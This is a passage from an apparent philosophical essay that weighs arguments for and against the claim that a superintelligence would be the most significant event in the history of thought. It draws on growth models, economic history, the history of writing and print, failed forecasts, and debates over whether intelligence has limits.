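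MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth of 2,400 percent against 4 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a lower ratio of roughly 80, since AI effort would double about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years. Either way, AI would add little to the total until it approached parity with human researchers, and would then dominate it very quickly. If the first capable AI workforce were equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, as they imagine, and about ten million people did research, AI would match human research effort in under a year and a half at 25-fold growth a year, and in under three years at fivefold growth.

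They then estimate what would happen in the decade after parity:

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over the decade | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

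The aggressive scenario assumes that AI systems also speed up the improvement of AI software. The conservative scenario is more interesting because it assumes so little. It doesn't include that speedup, and it supposes that training runs have stopped growing and the other two trends have slowed.

These totals are hard to interpret. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. Ten million times the present human effort would equal the work of about a hundred trillion researchers, and nobody knows what that many people could discover in a year.

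### From effort to discoveries

Ten million times the effort need not bring ten million times the discoveries. Economists relate the two with an idea production function. Ord uses the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which one can write as:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- Ȧ is the rate at which new knowledge arrives.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
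- A is the stock of knowledge that already exists.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) shows how far the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time. At 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Below 1 the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
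- φ (phi) shows how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Above 0, earlier discoveries speed up later ones. Below 0, they slow them down, because people have already made the easy ones. Ord writes φ as 1 − β, where β is the strength of this "fishing out".

If λ is 0.5, and we ignore the effect of existing knowledge for now, a hundredfold rise in effort multiplies the pace by the square root of 100, which is 10, so a century's progress takes a decade. If λ is 0.25, the same rise multiplies the pace by only about 3.2, and a century's progress takes about 32 years.

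| λ | Pace after a hundredfold rise in effort | Time for a century's progress | Rise in effort needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 times | 3 years | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 years | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 32 years | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 63 years | 10 billion times |

The ten-million-fold rise in the conservative scenario would be enough to increase the pace tenfold at any λ above about 0.14. So the argument can hold even if λ is quite low, provided the formula still applies to such large numbers.

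Fishing out raises the research effort required. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so φ is −1.4 and each discovery makes the next one harder. A 22-fold jump in effort would multiply the pace of progress by ten, but only at first. To hold that pace, effort would have to keep growing by 40 per cent a year, ten times its present growth rate, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, effort would have to rise a little over 600-fold. The conservative scenario far exceeds that, and they calculate it would yield over three hundred years' worth of technological progress in ten years. They then require a further tenfold rise in effort to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the scenario meets that as well.

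The calculation is weakest where it extrapolates far beyond its data. On an estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. A formula that fits a twentyfold rise may be badly wrong for a ten-million-fold one. In a note, they test an alternative formula in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, scaled so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as in the original. A ten-million-fold rise then lifts productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about thirteen times the present rate. But this formula omits fishing out, the tendency for discoveries to get harder as the easier ones are made, and they concede that under it the case "no longer seems clear". The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which formula holds at a scale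 nobody has observed.

Machines might also have a different λ from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that about half of the apparent stepping on toes is a fall in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an excellent researcher would not get worse as their number grew. But a thousand copies of one program would probably tend to try the same ideas, and duplicated work lowers λ.

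### A century of ideas in ten years

Economists usually estimate A in these models from productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a century of progress as a hundred years of productivity growth at about 1.25 per cent a year, after which the same inputs yield about three and a half times as much. A is therefore not a count of truths, and a result in logic or ethics can transform its subject without affecting measured productivity.

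They mean more than productivity, though. Their list of developments between 1925 and 2025 includes penicillin, jet aircraft and the transistor radio, as well as quantum theory, the structure of DNA, the theory of computation, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and game theory. Under politics and philosophy, they list new theories of justice, population ethics, existentialism, animal rights, second-wave feminism, decolonisation and the spread of fascism. They ask the reader to imagine all of this happening in the ten years after 1925.

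More researchers would plausibly have sped up the theorems and the theories, but it is much less obvious that they would have sped up feminism or decolonisation, which changed what millions of people believed and how they lived. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves stress that human thinking, learning and conversation would not accelerate along with the technology. They suggest picturing the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its technological change, but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Discoveries could accumulate much faster than people absorbed them.

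They also expect conceptual breakthroughs that nobody can foresee, and name quantum gravity, consciousness, decision theory and ethics among the subjects that people do not yet fully understand. Three of those four need few experiments or none, so a large increase in the amount of thinking might help most there. But ethics has always had many thinkers, and they still disagree about its foundations. More copies of a machine might not settle such questions either, and the argument from quantity would then have to assume that the machine thinks better than people, which it was meant to avoid.

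AI researchers expect a large acceleration, but not necessarily a quick one. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. Both medians have stayed the same since 2016, even though AI systems improved greatly in between. This suggests respondents relied on a general view of how progress works, a subject on which their knowledge of AI gives them no special authority.

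### Hanson's growth modes

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on data from the last hundred years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for earlier jumps in the rate of growth. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Within a mode, output doubles at regular intervals. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

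In a 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson put the economy's present doubling time at 15 years. If growth sped up about a hundredfold at each step, farming economies would have doubled roughly once every thousand years or more, and hunting economies once every hundred thousand or more. Another such step would cut the doubling time to weeks. In the message, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps starting within the next 50 years or so. In the later paper, he wrote of two weeks or less, within a century. Even a "slow" mode that doubled every two years would double twenty times in forty years, a millionfold increase.

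Hanson is right to say that the pattern "weakly suggests" this, since three growth modes give only two transitions to generalise from. The extrapolation also doesn't depend on any particular cause, so it supports the argument about AI researchers only if they start the next mode. And it concerns economic output, which can grow without anyone understanding more.

Another problem with the data is that nobody recorded what the world produced in 50,000 BC. According to an earlier version of Hanson's paper, the economist Brad De Long had joined standard output figures to older population figures, and Hanson adjusted the result to newer estimates of prehistoric population. The oldest output figures are therefore largely guesses about population. If they rise with population, that is poor evidence that larger populations had more ideas, because the estimation method partly guarantees that they will.

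Ben Garfinkel made the best-known objection of this kind in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, arguing that the data from before modern times are too weak to show growth accelerating. The objection applies most strongly to attempts to fit the whole record with one smoothly accelerating curve, as David Roodman did in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had cited that study's projection that output would become infinite this century if the past pattern continued, but Karnofsky himself expected only extremely fast growth until some physical limit stopped it.

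Karnofsky replied in *A note on historical economic growth* that he still thinks the data fit acceleration reasonably well, though he is far from confident. If the record instead shows separate modes of growth, he argues, one can ask whether a faster mode might follow. Nobody seems to dispute that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. He grants that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve. That seems fair, although separate modes would show only that growth can jump, and would give little reason to expect a jump at any particular time.

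Another reply does not rely on the ancient data. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from ordinary models of economic growth. If one assumes that machines can replace workers, these models typically predict explosive growth, because output pays for more machines and the machines produce more output. The report adds that even someone who trusts no model should give some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so before. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation does not depend on prehistoric figures either, because their estimates of λ and β come from data since 1930.

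### Early discoveries and new ones

If the argument works, it supports the content reading of the claim, which concerns how much is known. The strength of that support depends on what people would have discovered without the machines. At first sight, copies of good researchers would only make discoveries happen sooner. If a century's progress took a decade, the last discovery would arrive 90 years early and the average one about 45. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz, so this would be a similar head start, but several times longer and in every subject at once.

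But that comparison assumes that people would have kept up their present pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, that would require ever more researchers. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β, a human research workforce that stopped growing would need about 640 years to make what now counts as a century's progress. It would need about 270,000 years to make three centuries' worth, the amount the conservative scenario yields in ten years. The second number is not a literal forecast, since it extends a formula based on less than a century of data over a period longer than recorded history. Still, the human population cannot grow for ever, and if discoveries get harder at anything like this rate, there are many that people could understand but would never make. The machines' contingency could then be close to 1 for those discoveries, even if no truth is beyond human understanding.

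The case leaves the knower reading open. PASTA might be a collection of narrow systems, none of which understands a subject as a researcher does. One could then call it a very productive instrument and say that the knowers are the people who read its results. That description would fit less well if the machines produced three centuries of results in ten years, because people would have time to read hardly any of them. On the dependence reading, later thought would certainly build on what the machines had found, but people might have reached the same results without the machines. Whether they would have depends mainly on φ and on how long the number of human researchers could keep growing.

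## The objection from earlier changes in how people think

Many people who doubt the claim expect AI to matter a great deal, but doubt that it could matter more than language, writing or science did. Some argue that those came first and made everything since possible, including AI. Others argue that AI is one more way of organising what people know, like print or markets. Historians can also point out that scholars have made very large claims about writing and print, and that those claims shrank when checked.

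### Does whatever came first matter most?

The first argument relies on the dependence reading, which favours the earliest step in any series of developments. Nobody could build a superintelligence without language, so language would share the credit for whatever the machine discovered, in addition to the credit for everything else language has made possible.

But by the same reasoning, the origin of life was more significant than language, since language needed living speakers, and the formation of the Earth was more significant still. If we count only events in the history of thought, the most significant becomes the appearance of the first animal that could remember anything. The argument also gives odd results in smaller cases. Isaac Newton's mother took him out of school to run the family farm, and his schoolmaster, Henry Stokes, helped persuade her to send him back. If Newton would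 not otherwise have written the *Principia*, the argument makes Stokes's persuasion more significant than the book. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that formal science depended on coffee houses, rapid mail and journals. The argument would then make rapid mail more significant than any discovery scientists could not have made without it.

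If we judge an event by everything that would be missing without it, an earlier event always ranks above a later one that depends on it, so this test can't help us decide whether the machine contributes enough to be the most significant. Suppose, for illustration, that all the thinking that animals would ever have done without language is worth 1 unit, that language added 99, and that a superintelligence would add 1,000. Without the machine, the world would lack 1,000 units. Without language, it would lack 1,099, because there would be no machine either. Without life, it would lack all 1,100. The order would be the same if the machine added 10 units or 10 million.

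One could instead compare what each event added to what was there before it. Language then scores 99 and the machine 1,000, and the order depends on the figures, as it should. But this measure is unfair to inventions whose main use came later. Place-value notation, in which a digit's position determines its value, made sums easier when it was new, but it helped people design calculating machines only centuries later. The first speakers presumably didn't use language for anything like physics. If language gets credit for its distant consequences, though, a superintelligence should get credit for its own, and nobody knows what those would be.

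A better argument for ranking language first is that it might never have arisen. People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, so the world would probably have had writing even if one of them had failed to invent it. Language, as far as anyone knows, survives in only one species. If its origin was a fluke, Earth would probably have had almost no thought worth ranking without it, whereas a world that never built a superintelligence would still have logic, history and physics. This is a decent reason to put language first, but it depends on how unlikely language was, not on how early it came.

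### Large models as libraries and markets

Farrell, a political scientist, published the argument in the journal *Science* with a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They argue that large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to treat them as intelligent agents in the making.

A cultural technology, such as writing, print or Internet search, lets people use information that other people have created. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, lets large numbers of people coordinate by working from simplified summaries. Buyers, for example, don't need to know how a product is made or why it has become scarce, because the price summarises this in one number. Large models combine the two. They summarise a body of text too large for anyone to read, and they let people perform new operations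 on it, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is interacting indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Farrell and colleagues think that comparing large models with print and markets makes the models' potential impact look greater, because those technologies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But the comparison places AI alongside print and gives no particular reason to rank it first.

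They stop there because people, unlike any cultural technology, act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Print and libraries only transmit the results, and without people who have new ideas there would be nothing worth transmitting. They argue that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, that they are most accurate where their training data are plentiful and least accurate where something is new, and that making them larger will not turn them into agents.

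That last judgement looks less certain than it did in March 2025. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is correct, it cannot have been in any model's training data. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a mathematician worked it out with Claude, much as earlier mathematicians worked things out with a library. How good that reply is depends on whether the mathematician or Claude had the ideas.

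Their argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will reach superintelligence by enlarging present models, but it hardly weakens the claim about what a superintelligence would mean. They accept that an artificial system could in principle find out truths as people do, since human brains manage it, and they treat this as a separate question from what large models will do. The claim about superintelligence concerns that separate question, because it is about a system that conducts inquiry itself, which large models do not do if they are like libraries.

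Two of the four, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They acknowledge that focusing on language models downplays scientific uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold. That is a large omission for a claim about thought, because a program that predicts the shape of a protein nobody has measured produces information that no person had, even if biologists then use the program as a tool.

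### Has the singularity already happened?

Writers on AI often call the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which nobody can foresee what happens. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010) replied that the Singularity had already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi argued that the industrial revolution had the expected features. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, including people's mentality. Old limits of space and time disappeared, people embraced a fusion with machines, and markets and bureaucracies, which he counted as vast inhuman systems for processing information, began to run much of society.

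He called this a "semi-crank pet notion" but has kept it. In the 2026 essay, he and Farrell changed the dates, arguing that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution".

The comparison is most interesting for markets and bureaucracies. If these count as thinkers, something better than any individual at certain intellectual tasks existed long before the computer, and what does the thinking has already changed once. But Shalizi himself says that these systems are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. The price of copper reflects what buyers and sellers know about it, but nobody learns geology from the price, and people in the market still have to find things out themselves.

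Shalizi and Vinge may also mean different things by "singularity". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which describes the industrial age fairly well. He thought that the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, probably meant only the acceleration of normal progress. The industrial revolution could be a singularity in von Neumann's sense without being one in Vinge's, which involves a new thinker.

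In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was strictly a singularity, because people eventually developed new norms and institutions that made each one governable. Shalizi disagrees about the label, but both describe people living through enormous changes and learning to manage them. That is good evidence about changes in which people went on doing the thinking, but weaker evidence about a change in which they might not.

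People who expect a superintelligence also argue from continuity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil places organic life, brains capable of abstract thought and human technology on a single exponential curve, which reaches the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil expects something unprecedented because AI belongs to this long series. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* draws a similar but more cautious inference from Hanson's growth modes. The fact that AI continues something older therefore favours neither side by itself, because the conclusion depends on whether one thinks the series has been speeding up or consists of slow adjustments.

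### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the second of those views. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think about AI as they think about electricity or the Internet. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive over decades and that people will keep control of the technology. Those effects could still be large, since electricity and the Internet both transformed society.

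They separate four stages:

- **Invention** produces new methods, such as the large language model.
- **Innovation** turns methods into products that people and firms can use.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the spread of that use through society, which may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects. The main historical example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant reorganising the work and changing how they hired and trained people.

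Their examples from AI are less dramatic. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had been using the doctors' diagnosis to predict the disease. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

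All this is good evidence about economic effects, but the later stages matter less for a claim about thought. A theorem becomes known once someone proves it and others check it, and nobody has to redesign a factory first. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a similar exception in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it, so their case about misuse has to rest on other grounds. A mathematician working alone is in much the same position, but a medical researcher needs patients and approval for trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such experiments to set hard limits on how fast anyone can learn.

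Ideas also have to spread among researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. If that is because researchers with too much to read rely on well-known work, then large numbers of machine-written papers could entrench old ideas further. But this assumes that people still choose what to read, and the result might not hold if machines read the papers too.

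### Does the thesis cover a superintelligence?

A natural reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe present systems and their near successors, while the claim concerns a machine smarter than humanity. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which they signed, supports this reply. It looks for agreement between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agree that AI will mostly behave as a normal technology before any strong artificial general intelligence exists. They predict that AI will have saturated existing benchmarks by 2028 but will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Someone can accept all of that and also believe that a superintelligence would be the most significant event in the history of thought.

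But the reply does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which goes further than the joint statement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they extend their thesis to hypothetical systems that improve themselves, arguing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. In their view, people owe their power to their tools, and AI is a tool, so a better AI makes people more capable. They see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people acting with its help.

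This argument is nearly true by definition. If "people" always means people together with the machine, no machine can surpass them, even if they only switch it on. A fairer test is whether people and the machine together do better than the machine alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is hardly true in chess, where a human partner can do little better than play the program's moves. They think few other intellectual tasks are like chess. The question is then whether research would be like chess, which people could find out.

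Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Three later sources suggest that people had more room for improvement in these tasks than the prediction assumed, but none describes the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, in which AI would face a trained team with simple software. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that charitable giving is a poor test, because people often do it willingly. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology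 ventures*, reports that AI forecast better than people, but the forecasts were about business. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays people's claims that their AI systems have beaten prediction markets by wide margins. Its author believes them but admits that one such record could be luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the thesis. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither it nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. Even so, the five acknowledged mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods with little or no human help. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard this as a problem for their thesis, because they predicted that effects would lag behind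 capabilities, not that capabilities would stall. According to the guide, a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

This makes the thesis hard to refute but also limits what it can show. The guide calls it "a very weak claim" and says "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed the point. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows systems to take over much of human endeavour within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what follows the period they describe. They compare themselves with someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers. A superintelligence that conducted inquiry without people would come after the period they describe, so their evidence on diffusion does not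 apply to it.

### What writing did to the Vai

We can use the history of writing to test how well people judge such changes. In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that alphabetic writing helped the ancient Greeks separate myth from history and develop formal logic. Speech vanishes as soon as it is spoken, but a reader can put two written statements side by side and notice that they conflict. Goody later extended the argument to lists and tables, which make their writers classify things. Someone listing vegetables, for example, has to decide whether to include tomatoes.

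The idea is plausible but difficult to test, because most people who learn to read do so at school. If readers reason differently from non-readers, the cause might be reading or years of answering a teacher's questions. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the two by studying the Vai people of Liberia, and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai devised their own script in the nineteenth century. They learn it outside school, from friends and relatives, and use it mostly for letters and accounts. Some Vai also read Arabic, which they learn by studying the Qur'an, and some learn English at school.

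Scribner and Cole asked about 650 adults to sort objects into categories, memorise lists, reason from premises to conclusions, and say whether the sun and the moon could exchange names. If writing itself makes thought more abstract, readers of the Vai script should have done better than people who could not read. On these general tasks, they mostly did not. English schooling did make a difference, mainly to how well people could explain their answers.

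Follow-up studies found narrower effects that matched what people did with each script, and no general change in the mind. Readers of Vai were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, a skill much like writing a clear letter. They were also better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time, which fits a script whose characters each stand for a syllable. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at recalling a list in order as it grew one word longer each time, a task that resembles learning scripture by heart.

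Goody answered, fairly, that the changes he had in mind took generations and needed a body of written argument for people to criticise, which the Vai had not built up. Testing individuals could not reveal such changes. But this answer replaces the original thesis, that writing gives each reader a new kind of mind, with the thesis that writing allows a society to do certain things if the society also develops schools, libraries and habits of criticism.

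### Was it print or the printers?

Historians of print had a similar dispute. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press had transformed European learning, partly by making texts fixed and uniform. Scribes introduced new errors with each copy, while printers could issue hundreds of matching copies and correct the next edition. One of her examples was the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could compare the tables of Ptolemy and Copernicus in his own study and see that neither matched his observations.

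Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were far less reliable than this. Printers pirated each other's work and altered it. A pirated edition of Galileo's first book on his telescope appeared in Frankfurt within months of the original. Johns also discussed Tycho, who set up his own press and paper mill to control what appeared under his name. In his account, trust in print came from the long efforts of printers, booksellers and learned societies rather than from the machine itself. When the two historians debated in 2002, neither denied that print had mattered enormously. They disagreed about whether the credit belonged to the press or to the people who made print trustworthy.

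In both disputes, an early thesis credited a technology with a change that turned out to need institutions as well. That is a reason to discount similar claims about AI, such as the claim that people who use it will reason in a new way. The discount should be rough, since it rests on two famous cases that scholars noticed because the original claims were so large. It also applies less directly to superintelligence, because Goody and Eisenstein were describing how a tool affects its users, and a machine that did its own research would not need to change how anyone else thinks. People would still have to trust and absorb its results before they could change human understanding, and the history of print is a good guide to that process.

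### Forecasts that failed

People have also been bad at predicting where thought would go next. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams treated the rate at which coal production doubled as a law of technological acceleration and extended it to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards human-level AI in two months. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. When Vinge made his forecast in 1993, he mentioned a critic's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To be more definite, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right.

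People who expected thought to slow down or stop have a poor record too. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress in the arts and sciences was nearing its end, and that molecular biologists had already answered most of their field's great questions. Four years later, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and the field grew enormously. In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that researchers would make no more discoveries to match evolution or quantum mechanics. Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had expected. Horgan's forecast has still held up better than Stent's, because this discovery arguably amended the existing picture of the universe without replacing it. Horgan also won a 2002 bet with the physicist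 Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020.

Fisher and Severini think that disagreements about the future of AI are largely disagreements about history, and this record fits their view. Adams generalised from coal, and Stent from a decade in which molecular biologists had solved their biggest problems. Good's wrong dates do not weaken the claim, but Horgan's argument does bear on it. If he is right that people have already found the deepest truths about nature, a superintelligence would have few discoveries of that size left to make in the sciences, however clever it was. Stent's view does not have this consequence because, according to Vinge, Stent said that the creation of an intelligence greater than our own would be enough to overturn his forecast.

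## The objection from the limits of intelligence

Horgan thought the sciences were running out of deep truths. Other critics think intelligence itself is limited, so that no machine could be much better than people at finding truths, however many remain. Their reasons are quite different, and some conflict.

### No single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks each species has its own bundle of mental abilities. People picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, he wrote, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius near the top and a superintelligence far above, but nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which people can't do, yet nobody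 concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects machines to have other bundles of abilities, many of them strange to us, and so to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the same objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a reply to the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people were now in the singularity. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting. A language model has no body or needs, and its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while it runs. Yet it will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fail at something any child can do. Riemer and Peter conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a person or a language model is more intelligent.

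Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* gives a good reply to Kelly. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is much better than the author at all of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder. This conclusion requires no formula for weighing speed against throwing. Mathematicians call the relation dominance. If two systems have scores a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ on n abilities, the first dominates the second when every aᵢ is at least as high as bᵢ and at least one is higher. Each comparison is within a single ability, so the abilities need no common unit.

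A reader commented under the Princeton piece that everyone knows the skills of a centre fielder, but nobody has as good a list for intelligence. That is true, but the claim about the history of thought depends only on the abilities used in inquiry, such as proving things, noticing anomalies and judging which questions matter. A machine could be very bad at tasks outside inquiry, such as finding acorns, and still do all the leading work in physics.

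Kelly also argues that nothing could dominate people in this way. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, he says, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He notes that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although for each task there is some machine that does. But this kind of trade-off holds between designs that use similar resources. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre uses millions of times as much. The data centre could run a separate specialist system for every ability, and Tegmark's description of superintelligence allows for a cluster of systems.

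The objection still has some force. Dominance ranks machines above people without measuring how far above, so it can't support definitions like Chalmers's, which compares the machine's lead over people with people's lead over mice. And if the abilities are separate, machines will probably overtake people in them one at a time, as the Princeton piece predicts. The last ability in which people led might be a minor one, and it would then be odd to call the day they lost that lead the greatest event in the history of thought.

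### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks people could build a thinking machine, but denies that it could think anything that people cannot. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, supports this with the theory of computation. With a little filling in, the argument goes:

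1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Some computers are universal. They have a set of elementary operations from which they can build up whatever any other computer does.
3. A human brain is universal in this sense. A person with enough pencils and paper can work through the steps of any program.
4. So a human brain can think anything that a machine can, given enough time and memory.
5. Technology can supply the time and memory.

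Deutsch explained the last step to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. He also considered whether some ideas might need a special organ that people lack. He said any such organ would only send signals and adjust chemicals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the same job.

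The weak step is the fourth, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child would have no idea what the symbols were for and could not work out a forgotten rule again. If "think" in step 4 means carrying out a computation, the argument is sound but proves too little, and if it means understanding, computational universality doesn't establish the step.

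Deutsch makes a separate argument about understanding in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the same discussion quotes. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If it lacks something that no automation could supply, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing that is much like believing in the supernatural. But something that people can't explain may still have an explanation, just as quantum theory is beyond every chimpanzee without being supernatural.

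Deutsch would answer that people can explain things, chimpanzees can't, and there is no level above explaining. But whether there is a higher level is the point in dispute, and something he told Patel makes it harder to settle from the theory of computation. He guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If so, an ape's brain is already adequate hardware for physics, yet no ape has ever done any. What a mind can understand therefore also depends on its software, and people's software might have limits too. Deutsch thinks it doesn't, because every specific claim of a limit he has met is a bad explanation. He accepts that no experiment could prove him wrong.

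### Understanding that takes a million years

Deutsch may be right that no truth is closed to people, but he grants that speed limits what they can do. One example he gave Patel is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a list of cities. People could not solve some instances within the age of the universe.

If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, a year of its thinking would take the person a million years, which no one would live to finish. Kelly similarly objects that universality makes all computers equivalent only "if you ignore time". The gap can also be worse than a fixed multiple. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer sometimes needs exponentially more steps to imitate a quantum computer, whose theory Deutsch founded.

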